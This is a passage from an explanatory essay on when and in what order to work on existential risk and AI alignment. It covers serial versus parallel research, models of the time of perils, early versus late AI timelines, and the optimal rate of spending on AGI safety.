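Suppose solving an enabling problem is worth 5 units by itself. Three later problems are worth 100, 60 and 40 units, and solving the enabling problem raises the chances of solving them by 10, 20 and 5 percentage points. That help is worth 10 + 12 + 2 = 24 units, so solving the enabling problem is worth 29 units in total. If the same effort spent directly on one of the later problems would do 15 units of good, the enabling problem is worth nearly twice as much.

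But the help is worthless if it arrives too late. If q is the chance that it arrives in time, the enabling problem is worth 5 + 24q units, which is more than the 15 from direct work only if q is more than 10 ÷ 24, or about 42%. Direct work is also better if the help is certain to arrive in time but is less than about 42% as large as people hoped. The two discounts multiply, so with an 80% chance of arriving in time and half the hoped-for effect, the enabling problem is worth 5 + 24 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 14.6 units, slightly less than direct work.

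It is easy to overestimate the value of basic research to later problems, because almost any piece of it might help with a long list of them. If a project is assumed to add 2 percentage points to the chance of solving each of ten problems worth 100 units, its estimated value rises by 20 units, even though hardly anyone can distinguish a 2-point increase from no increase.

Different kinds of help can also overlap. Either of two tools might raise the chance of solving the 100-unit problem from 50% to 60% on its own, but using both might raise it only to 62%. Once somebody has built one, the other adds 2 units instead of 10. Neither adds anything unless somebody then works on the problem itself.

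Solving some enabling problems saves time on later problems instead of raising the odds of solving them. Suppose a team has two jobs to do one after the other. Each takes four years, and each causes a loss of 100 units a year from now until it is finished. A tool that takes a year to build would shorten each job by nine months. Building it for one job would delay that job by three months, but building it for both is worthwhile. The second job would finish six months sooner, and the total loss would fall from 400 + 800 = 1,200 units to 425 + 750 = 1,175. If the team built the tool only after finishing the first job, the total would rise to 1,225, so the tool is worth building only if it comes first.

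### A chain of hurdles

If success requires solving every problem in a chain, failing to solve the last one prevents success just as much as failing to solve the first. The fact that later problems depend on the first is therefore not enough reason to give it priority.

Suppose the chances of passing three hurdles, each given success at the earlier ones, are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The chance of passing all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Raising the first chance by 0.1 increases this to 0.40, raising only the second by the same amount increases it to 0.432, and raising only the third increases it to 0.405. The gain is always 0.1 times the product of the other two chances, so it is largest for the hurdle that people are least likely to pass. A hurdle's position doesn't affect the gain, because a product is the same in any order.

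(Costs may differ, of course. If it is ten times cheaper to add 0.1 to the first chance than to the middle one, the first is the better buy, but then the reason is tractability.)

One argument for starting with the first hurdle is that the others can wait. Suppose there will be one budget before the first hurdle and another after it, and each can raise the chance of clearing one hurdle by 0.1. Suppose also that the middle hurdle has room for only one such improvement, and that nobody knows how to improve the chance of clearing the last. If the first budget goes to the first hurdle and the second to the middle one, the overall chance is 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the first budget goes to the middle hurdle, the second can't improve any of the chances, and the overall chance stays at 0.432.

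Even this advantage depends on what later money could achieve. If the middle hurdle has room for two improvements, both budgets should go there, because that gives 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. Someone who argues for working on the earliest hurdle has to show that later people will have the money and time to deal with the next hurdle, and that extra work on that next hurdle now would add little to what they will do.

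### Is this century the first hurdle?

Arguments for reducing existential risk often start from the point that a very large number of future centuries depend on humanity surviving this one, which makes preventing extinction now look overwhelmingly important. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he examined the argument with a simple model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and he developed his case further in *High risk, low reward*.

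In the simple model, every century that humanity gets through is worth the same amount, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − r, through the first two (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, that comes to only four centuries' worth of value. With a risk of 0.1%, it is 999.

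Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk, lowering it from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival brings this century's value, v, plus an expected future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50v. Both gains are worth 0.5v, the value of half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century, because humanity would still face the risk in each later century.

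If the work lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, it is less valuable when the background risk is high. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% per century and 0.5v when it is 2%.

Thorstad also tried more generous assumptions. If a century's value is proportional to the square of its position in the series, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 4.5v. If centuries have equal value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be an extraordinary achievement but worth only five-ninths of v.

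The main reply is that the risk may not stay so high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they acquire the technology to destroy themselves, and become much safer if they survive it. In the language of hurdles, the first few would be hard and all the rest easy. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level for good. Write S for the value of the future from that point on. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

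fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S.

The first term is always less than v. The second term multiplies the added chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. In Thorstad's figures for removing a tenth of a 20% risk, the result depends heavily on N and on the risk in later centuries.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
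|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it is worth spending a great deal to survive it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils would make reducing existential risk enormously valuable, but doubts that we are in one. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, which Thorstad finds too vague to support the large fall in risk that the hypothesis requires. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies spend more on safety, because survival comes to matter more to them than extra consumption. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis.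 But in the model danger comes from consumption, whereas people who fear extinction mostly worry about new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer others to pay for it. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks.

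He gave only a footnote to the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils by giving civilisation a way to control the other dangers. Harris (2023) outlined the paper in *Summary*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader called Larks objected that most believers in the hypothesis hold it mainly for this reason. Another reader, titotal, defended this choice because one paper can't settle everything, but came to agree that the argument deserved more than a footnote. Wei Dai asked what could cause a 10% risk in every century for ever. He argued that once a civilisation had developed nearly all the technology there is, it could build defences against every known danger without worrying about new inventions. He put the chance of a threat with no affordable defence at perhaps 20%. But another reader pointed out that AI might itself be a lasting danger if people have to keep it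 under control in every century.

Thorstad's criticisms of the three arguments are reasonable, but they don't justify using the simple model alone. For someone who gives a 10% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, and a 90% chance to the simple model, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 16v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v. That is seventeen times the simple model's answer, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely case. The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate well. Still, the value falls back to a tenth of a century's value only for someone who is very confident that the risk will stay high.

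### When the dependence is uncertain

So far the team has known that A can't start without C. In practice, people often disagree about which problems depend on which, and then the right order depends on how soon they would discover a mistake.

If A doesn't need C after all, the best order is B, A, D, C, which costs 625 instead of 710. But if the team skips C and finds out only after four years on A that the work is useless without it, the team has to do C, start A again and leave D until last, at a total cost of 1,170. On these figures, doing C first is better if there is more than about a 16% chance that A needs it. If the team would notice the mistake after six months, the total cost of wrongly skipping C is only 767.5, and C should go first only if the chance is above about 60%. It is therefore often reasonable to skip a supposed prerequisite and see what happens when the work would fail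 quickly and visibly, but even a modest suspicion that the prerequisite is needed is a good reason to do it first when the work would seem to go well until the end.

A third option is to test whether A needs C. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does, and a month's test after finishing B would settle the question. The test delays the other three jobs by a month, which adds 115 ÷ 12, or about 10 units, to the total. The expected total is then about 677, compared with 710 for doing C first regardless and 696 for skipping C and noticing after six months if that was a mistake.

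If a plan rests on several uncertain assumptions, the quickest way to find out whether it can work may be to test them out of order. Lenstra and Shmoys give a rule for inspecting a machine that works only if all its parts do. The inspector divides the cost of testing each part by the chance that it will fail, and starts with the part that has the lowest result. Suppose the three hurdles are independent assumptions with the same chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and that testing them takes one, two and four months. Using time instead of cost, the results are 10, 4 and 20, so the second hurdle should be tested first. If testing stops at the first failure, it takes 4.3 months on average, compared with 4.6 if the hurdles are tested in their original order.

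The team may also not know how long each job will take. *Simple Approximation Algorithms for Minimizing the Total Weighted Completion Time* (Jäger and Warode, 2023) gives a rule for this case. The team adds each blocked job's cost of delay to that of a prerequisite it can work on now, then divides its effort among the available jobs in proportion to their totals. In the example, A's 100 units are added to C's 5, so C gets 105 ÷ 145, or 72%, of the effort, while B gets 21% and D gets 7%. The team recalculates the shares whenever it finishes a job. If the jobs take as long as before, the total cost is about 868, 22% above the minimum. The cost is never more than twice the minimum, which is the best guarantee possible without using the durations. But the rule assumes that a team loses no time by dividing its effort, which is rarely true of people doing research.

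Using this rule still requires knowing how much harm is waiting behind each job. Jäger and Warode mention work by other researchers on cases where each job waits for at most one other and people have only a prediction of that amount. Sharing the effort limits the damage in these cases too. The guarantee weakens as the prediction gets worse, but only up to a limit set by how many of the jobs are independent of one another.

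Sometimes two groups each insist that their own problem must come first. If each problem had to be fully solved before work on the other could begin, nobody could solve either. Usually, though, a rough solution to one is enough to start on the other. A food safety agency may need experience from inspections before it can write a good rule, and a rule before it can inspect anyone. It can send out a few inspectors with a provisional rule and revise the rule after their first visits.

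## How much of the work has to be done one step after another?

Research, like the hospital ward, can contain a chain of steps that must follow one another. Such work is serial, while people can divide up parallel work and do the parts at the same time. With n equally able workers, W person-years of work and a longest chain of L years, a project takes at least

max(W ÷ n, L) years.

Hiring more people lowers W ÷ n but not L, so work must start at least L before the deadline, however many people are hired. Suppose two projects each need 100 person-years of work and are due in 12 years. The first consists of 100 separate one-year tasks, so 100 people could start it 11 years from now and still finish on time. The second includes a series of tasks that must be done in order and take ten years, so somebody has to start on them within two years.

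Toby Ord used the term "serial depth" for how much of the work has to be done one step after another, in a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risk for the Global Priorities Project, a research group. Builders of a skyscraper have to finish the structure of one storey before they can start the next, so they may have to begin early. Ord thought that work on a risk could also have to begin early if avoiding the risk takes a lot of new and deep research. But of the timing effects he discussed, he was least sure of this one. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most.

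He referred readers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM. Brooks observed that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to stop work to teach the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 20 has 190. This is a problem of hiring late, though, so a field that will need many trained people near a deadline may have to recruit them years earlier, even for work that divides easily.

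### A model with 25-year chains

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers in 2022. He supposed that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, would take 1,000 person-years of research. People could do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 would consist of four pieces that take 25 consecutive years each.

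The four long pieces can be done at the same time, so 40 people could finish everything in 25 years. Four of them would do the long pieces, and the other 36 would each do five of the 180 short ones. With 184 people, the short pieces would be finished after five years. By then 92% of the work would be done, but the long pieces would take another 20 years.

If AGI is 26 years away and the long serial pieces of alignment work take 25 years, there is one year of slack. Suppose a research project would immediately complete all 900 person-years of parallel work, but would also bring AGI forward by two years. That leaves 24 years for the 25-year pieces, so alignment fails. Finishing the parallel work early gains little, because 36 people could have done it in time anyway. Freeing those people doesn't help either, because they can't make the serial pieces go any faster.

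Soares was answering researchers who say their work makes AI more capable but advances alignment even more, so it does good on balance. He thinks most such work does more harm than good, because it advances research that could be divided among many people but leaves less time for research that must be done one step after another. Many people can study the behaviour of existing AI systems at once, he argues, but a theoretical understanding of minds and goals takes long chains of thought. He is more favourable to theoretical research that might also make AI more capable, since it advances the step-by-step work and the people who do it are less likely to publish results that speed up AI.

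He calls the model a toy, and AGI arriving in 26 years is its most dramatic case. Losing two years changes the outcome only if AGI arrives between 25 and 27 years from now. If it is 40 years away, there are still 13 years to spare after the loss, and if it is 15 years away, the long pieces will be late either way.

A fairer test uses probabilities. Suppose there is a 6% chance that AGI would arrive in those two critical years, a 50% chance that it would arrive later, and an 80% chance that people finish the parallel work in time. Without the project, the chance of success is 0.56 × 0.8 = 44.8%. If the project delays the serial work by two years but raises the 80% to 90%, the chance is 0.50 × 0.9 = 45%, so the gain and the loss almost cancel. But if people were already 95% likely to finish the parallel work, a project that made this certain would still lower the chance of success from 53.2%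 to 50%. Soares's conclusion holds when parallel work is already in good supply, as he believes it is.

Few individual projects bring AGI forward by close to two years. Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI on people's judgements of its answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) guessed that his work on it and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. With the probabilities above, even a week would mean a loss of about 0.06 percentage points. One reader thought the effect was far larger, because RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

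### Is safety research unusually serial?

Long chains of steps in safety research are a problem only if people can build dangerous AI through shorter ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, made this comparison in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013; FAI means "friendly AI"). He argued that safe AI depends more on mathematics and insight, whereas people can piece together unsafe AI from many parts using brute computing power. Extra researchers would then speed up unsafe AI more than safe AI. He concluded that slower economic growth might improve humanity's chances by leaving more time to think.

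Christiano objected in the discussion that followed. He divided the argument into five claims, one of which was that serial depth is the main extra difficulty of safety research. He didn't see how anyone could give any of the five more than even odds, and he gave all of them together less than 1%. He also compared AI to a dam, saying it would be odd to claim that putting more people to work on a dam makes them less likely to understand it by the time it is built. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable if you split it into enough steps. He put the odds that safety depends more on serial insight at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 in favour.

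Neither of them had measurements, and they were arguing about a mathematical theory of self-improving AI. Many safety researchers now run experiments on trained models, and Soares himself considers that work easier to divide. Another participant pointed out that institutions such as peer review already help people divide work that looks serial, and that mathematicians have explored new areas quickly as a result.

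Christiano's later argument is a more serious objection to starting the chains early. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. Suppose the last five years of a 25-year chain need such systems, and the systems appear three years before the danger does. The chain will then finish two years after the danger appears, even if people start it 50 years before. Lengthening those three years would reduce the delay.

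An early start may also gain less than it seems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Christiano estimated that a year's lead in safety research might shrink to 11 months after five years and to 8 months after ten, because other people would rediscover the same things. This applies less to the long theoretical pieces, if hardly anyone else is working on them.

### Trying several ideas at once

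Some chains are long only because few people are looking for the next step. Suppose a chain has five steps. Each step needs a new idea, which takes one team four years on average to find, and then a year of checking. One team would take 25 years on average to finish the chain. If ten teams search independently, are as likely to succeed in any month as in any other, and share what they find at once, the average search takes 0.4 years and the chain takes 7. With a hundred teams the chain takes 5.2 years, because adding teams doesn't shorten the five years of checking.

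*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study for the US Air Force, examines whether to run competing projects at the same time. Earlier research that Nelson built on had concluded that competing projects are most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development, and he found the case for them clearest when the technical advance sought is large. Alignment theory seems to meet both conditions, since it needs little equipment and still requires large advances.

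But the ten teams need to search in different places. If they all learned the subject from the same few people and share the same mistaken concepts, they may do little better than one. Soares thinks researchers in a field usually build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three such rounds, he argues, no number of researchers will complete them in five years.

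His evidence comes from the history of mathematics and physics, and he considers 25 years optimistic. Some discoveries did take that long. Max Planck introduced energy quanta in 1900, and physicists had no full theory of quantum mechanics until 1925. But physicists in that period had to wait for experiments and live through a world war, and there were far fewer of them than there are today. Einstein needed only eight years to get from his first idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907 to the final equations of general relativity. Such cases show how long discoveries took, which may be much longer than they had to take. There is decent evidence that deep research can include five or ten years of steps that must be done in sequence, but the 25 years in Soares's model are a guess.

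### Epoch AI's analysis

The same question arises when AI systems do the research. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, discusses it in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The paper begins with a difference between goods and ideas. A second identical robot factory doubles output, but a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

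Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of a factory would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once, and so would software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If R is the amount of research effort available and P is the amount that people or AI systems can use at one time, then

effective effort = min(R, P).

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 AI researchers and can use all of them. If the number of researchers doubles every month while the number it can use doubles every six months, after a year it will have about 41 million researchers and useful work for 40,000, so more than 99.9% of them will add nothing.

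Standard growth models leave out P, so in them doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell asks what happens to an intelligence explosion if P is included. If P grows at least as fast as R, nothing changes. If P grows more slowly than R but faster than the technology that the research is improving, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If P grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

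These conditions are not a forecast, because hardly anyone has studied how fast P grows. The past is a poor guide, since Trammell thinks research was usually limited by a shortage of researchers rather than by the need to work in sequence. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Safety researchers could run the same test on their own problems. If a thousand agents solved an alignment problem no sooner than ten did, that would be better evidence than stories about Einstein that the work requires a long chain of steps.

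Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with everything the others know, and this could cause a large one-time rise in P. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A low P limits how much AI researchers can help with alignment, but it also slows down the work that makes AI more dangerous.

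### Can faster researchers shorten a chain?

More copies of an AI researcher can't shorten a strictly serial chain of work, but copies that think faster can. How much they help depends on how much of the time is spent thinking. The table shows two invented chains of 25 years. The theoretical one consists of 22 years of thinking, 1 of experiments and 2 of waiting for people to make decisions. The experimental one consists of 10 years of thinking, 12 of experiments and 3 of waiting.

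| What becomes faster | Theoretical chain (years) | Experimental chain (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 25 |
| Thinking, 50 times | 3.4 | 15.2 |
| Also experiments, twice | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| Also human decisions, twice | 1.9 | 7.7 |

Fast AI researchers would therefore shorten the theoretical work that worries Soares most by the greatest amount, provided they were good enough at it and people could trust the results. Experiments are harder to speed up because, as Trammell notes, a training run consists partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

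AI might also choose better experiments, and so need fewer rounds of them. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts on this skill, often called research taste, and estimated that it doubles with every 4.6 points of progress on an index of AI capability. One version of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used about 8 points. With the new figure, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes AI research accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. This is a reason to expect the chain of experiments to get shorter, but the simulations assume that the trend continues, and they measure progress per unit of computing, which could double without shortening the wait for each result.

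People may then become the main source of delay. In the growth model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress eventually slows if humans keep some essential research tasks, however much computing power is available. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. In their simulation, growth explodes within six years once AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The two results are compatible because only the first applies to a case where people keep some tasks for good.

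Some tasks stay with people because of rules and habits, which smarter AI won't remove by itself. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics approvals and data agreements that take many months, and journal revisions that can take years. Alignment researchers inside an AI company avoid most of these delays, but they may still have to wait for computing time, or for managers to decide whether a safety test is good enough to rely on. Governments are usually even slower.

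These waits matter more when everything else speeds up. Suppose a safety problem takes nine years of thinking and one year of human decisions, and the danger is 12 years away, leaving two years to spare. If AI speeds up both the thinking and the danger's arrival tenfold, the safety work takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 years, but the danger arrives in 1.2. If people could cut the time for decisions from a year to three months, perhaps by agreeing beforehand what evidence they will accept, the work would take 1.15 years and finish just in time.

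## When should work begin if nobody knows when the danger will arrive?

Nobody can calculate slack without a deadline. If a safety problem needs ten years of work, a team has ten years to spare if dangerous AI is twenty years away, but is already five years late if it is five years away. Waiting for a firm date doesn't solve this, because forecasts may stay vague until there is only time for short projects. The team therefore has to consider several possible dates, and estimate how likely each one is and how much the work would help if it turned out to be right.

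### What can wait and what can't

In 2014 many people who worried about AI thought they had decades to prepare. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers what they should do first.

His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safer, and then learn that another risk mattered more, that she would have been more useful in AI policy than in research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she would have achieved more by doing the work later.

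Other work is worth more the earlier it happens. People heading in the wrong direction waste less effort if they find out in the first year rather than the tenth. Ord calls this course setting, and counts his own essay as an example. Getting a degree or making an organisation run better helps in every year that follows. Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, and an hour spent building a movement could lead to a hundred hours of later work, since recruits bring in other recruits. But recruitment slows once most of the people likely to join have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

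Nearsightedness is also less of a problem when building up money, skills, supporters and political influence, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. Research on a specific danger is much harder to redirect. Ord thought such research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. On those guesses, an hour spent on growth in 2014 would have done over a hundred times as much good as an hour of specific research.

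Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median date among those ranked in the top 100 AI researchers was 2050. That left about 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. Ord advised concentrating on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and leaving most research on specific risks to the decades after that. Career advice would change accordingly, from building the movement, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

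He allowed for some early research, for example to find out whether a risk is real, to win academic respect for the subject, or to give donors something concrete to support. One reader thought he should allow for more. The reader argued that people who only talk about research attract others who like to talk, and that doing interesting research would bring in people who want to do it. People also learn things by doing some of the work that they wouldn't learn by planning it.

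A second comment pointed out that AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50. If most safety research will happen more than 20 years from now, someone working now will do a larger share of the research completed before AI arrives in the 10-year case.

### Early dangers get less work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used the same idea to argue for starting more research early. He compared making AI safe if it reached roughly human level within 20 years with making it safe if that took 20 to 70 years. With little time, researchers may have to assume a particular kind of AI and solve only that case, whereas with decades they can look for a more general answer or train more people first. The nature of other risks can also depend on when they arrive. According to the EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, if climate change has large effects within a decade,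 the likely cause is some unforeseen feedback rather than the gradual build-up of emissions.

His model starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard AI safety is. Suppose the work needed is equally likely to be between 10 and 100 worker-years, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Increasing the total from 10 worker-years to 100 then raises the chance of success by a third. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 raises the chance by another third, but takes ten times as many extra worker-years. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the total work, x:

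P(x) = a + c ln x, so one more unit of work adds about c/x.

In this example c is 1 ÷ (3 ln 10), or about 0.145. One more worker-year adds about 0.145 percentage points to the chance of success if others do 100 worker-years, and a tenth of that if they do 1,000. As with the risks due in 10 and 50 years, the effect of today's contribution depends on how much work people will do in total before the deadline, so it makes less difference if AI comes late.

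Multiplying the gain by the probability of each scenario, and by how relevant today's work would be to it, gives

value of early work ÷ value of late work = (probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (relevance to early ÷ relevance to late) × (total work on late ÷ total work on early).

The last fraction has the late scenario in the numerator because the gain from extra work is proportional to 1 divided by the total amount of work. The middle fraction accounts for nearsightedness. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of all three fractions from his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the late one, and that the late problem would get 10 times as much work. The result is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work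 does about three times as much good if it is aimed at early AI rather than late AI.

### If work attracts more work

This calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. Ord argues the opposite in his case for growth, and Cotton-Barratt built a second model in which any work attracts more work.

Suppose researchers have done 50 worker-years on the early problem and 150 on the late one. One more worker-year increases the total by 2% for the early problem and 0.67% for the late one. If attention to each problem grows in proportion to the work already done on it, the total stays 2% or 0.67% higher until the deadline, whenever that is. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 worker-years or 10,000. The late problem's larger eventual total therefore no longer matters, and only past work counts.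 The median estimate was that the late problem had received 3 times as much work, so the ratio of the value of early work to late work is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on the late problem is therefore about one and a half times as valuable.

The two models give different results because a worker-year spent preparing for late AI adds little to a very large total in the first model, while in the second it leads to more work later. Cotton-Barratt chose them to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between.

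Both results are based on few estimates. Eight researchers estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other ratios without one. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. The second gives 0.17 and 17. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. He also acknowledged that the assumption of logarithmic returns strongly affects the result. If the gain from extra work fell with the square root of the total, the first model would give 0.22 × 1.5 × √10, or about 1.04, and the two problems would have almost equal priority.

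His conclusions were therefore modest. Neither problem is more important than the other by several orders of magnitude, so a very good opportunity in one is likely to be better than an ordinary one in the other. People who work on late AI should mostly try to attract more people. Early AI might deserve more attention than it was getting in 2015, partly because preparing for it is thankless. Somebody who spends twenty years preparing for a danger with a 1% chance of arriving will probably look foolish afterwards, even if preparing was the right decision.

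The probabilities have changed a lot since then. A ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance of early arrival, if AI is certain to come in one period or the other. With the other medians unchanged, early work wins in the first model if the chance is above about 6%, and in the second if it is above 25%. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. That is about the chance the researchers of 2015 gave it of arriving within twenty, and the two models would still give opposite answers. Someone who puts the chance at 40% would get 10 from the first model and 2 from the second, which favours early work in both. But the other ratios would need new estimates too, especially because the second model depends on work having time to attract more work, and five years is much less time than twenty.

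### How fast to spend the money

Donors have a similar choice between spending now and saving for later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model to find the best plan.

In one model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over how companies develop AGI, or save. Savings grow by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% a year in the long run. Doubling a year's spending on research makes research grow only 23% faster. Research goes out of date slowly, but influence fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years. Influence also becomes more expensive as more people compete for it.

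In the model, research and influence together make up preparedness. As preparedness rises, the chance that AGI goes well climbs slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A program searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over all possible AGI arrival dates. It gives later dates less weight, by 2% a year, because some other catastrophe might make the work useless before then.

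The table shows the best average share of the funder's money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the gain in the chance of success compared with always spending 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 37.6%) | 18% (gain 18.4%) | 15% (gain 11.8%) |
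| Medium | 30% (gain 39.3%) | 12% (gain 14.9%) | 10% (gain 12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12.3%) | 8% (gain 5.9%) | 5–6.5% (gain 1.6%) |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 12% would raise a 25% chance of success to 28%. Elsewhere in the article, Cook and Corlouer put the gain in the middle case at around 30%, about twice the figure in their table. They estimated that donors were spending at most 3% a year, and concluded that donors should spend at least 5%, and as much as 35% in some cases.

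Early dates favour fast spending because the model gives no value to money left over when AGI arrives. If safety is hard, the funder should spend fastest of all when AGI is probably near, since there will be no later chance, and slowest when it is probably far off. In the second case, spending now would barely raise the chance of success, because preparedness is still on the flat part of the curve. It is better to let the money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part.

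The model has about 40 inputs, most of them guesses. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more." One input, the $32.3 billion he counted as available to effective altruism, was soon wrong. More than half of it was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the article appeared. In the model's default case, halving the starting money lowers the chance of success by 31%. Spending 4% a year instead of following the best plan lowers it by less than that in all nine cases. Losing the money is therefore a bigger danger than spending it at the wrong speed, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that savings will grow.

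Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it mostly leaves out research by people the funder doesn't pay. The model also assumes that the date of AGI is fixed, so money can't buy a delay, and that there is always something else worth funding that is only slightly worse than the last thing. One reader suspected that spending much faster would do harm, for example by giving the movement a reputation for wasting money.

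The economist Phil Trammell, whose analysis of parallel research came up earlier, thought the approach broadly right for someone who controls the whole budget, but doubted that anyone does. When there are several funders, each one's best plan depends on how the others will respond. Suppose a large foundation wants total spending on AI safety to reach $60 million this year. If a small donor reads the model and gives $10 million now instead of next year, the foundation can give $50 million and save the other $10 million. The donor has changed whose money is spent first, but not how much is spent this year. Cook replied that funders in this field have similar enough goals to be treated roughly as a single funder. They plausibly want to act that way, but they can only do so if they tell each other their plans.

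Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the figures unreliable. One concerned the "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend quickly. In the model, an alarm that lets the funder spend 20% of the money in a year raises the chance of success by 56%. Trammell noticed that the value of spending after the alarm seemed to depend on whether the money is counted in dollars or in millions. Cook answered that this error should not affect the main results, which assume no spending after an alarm, but that it does affect the 56% figure. Such details change the exact percentages in the table, but not its general lesson that people who expect AGI soon should spend much faster than people who don't.

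### Slow projects under a broad forecast

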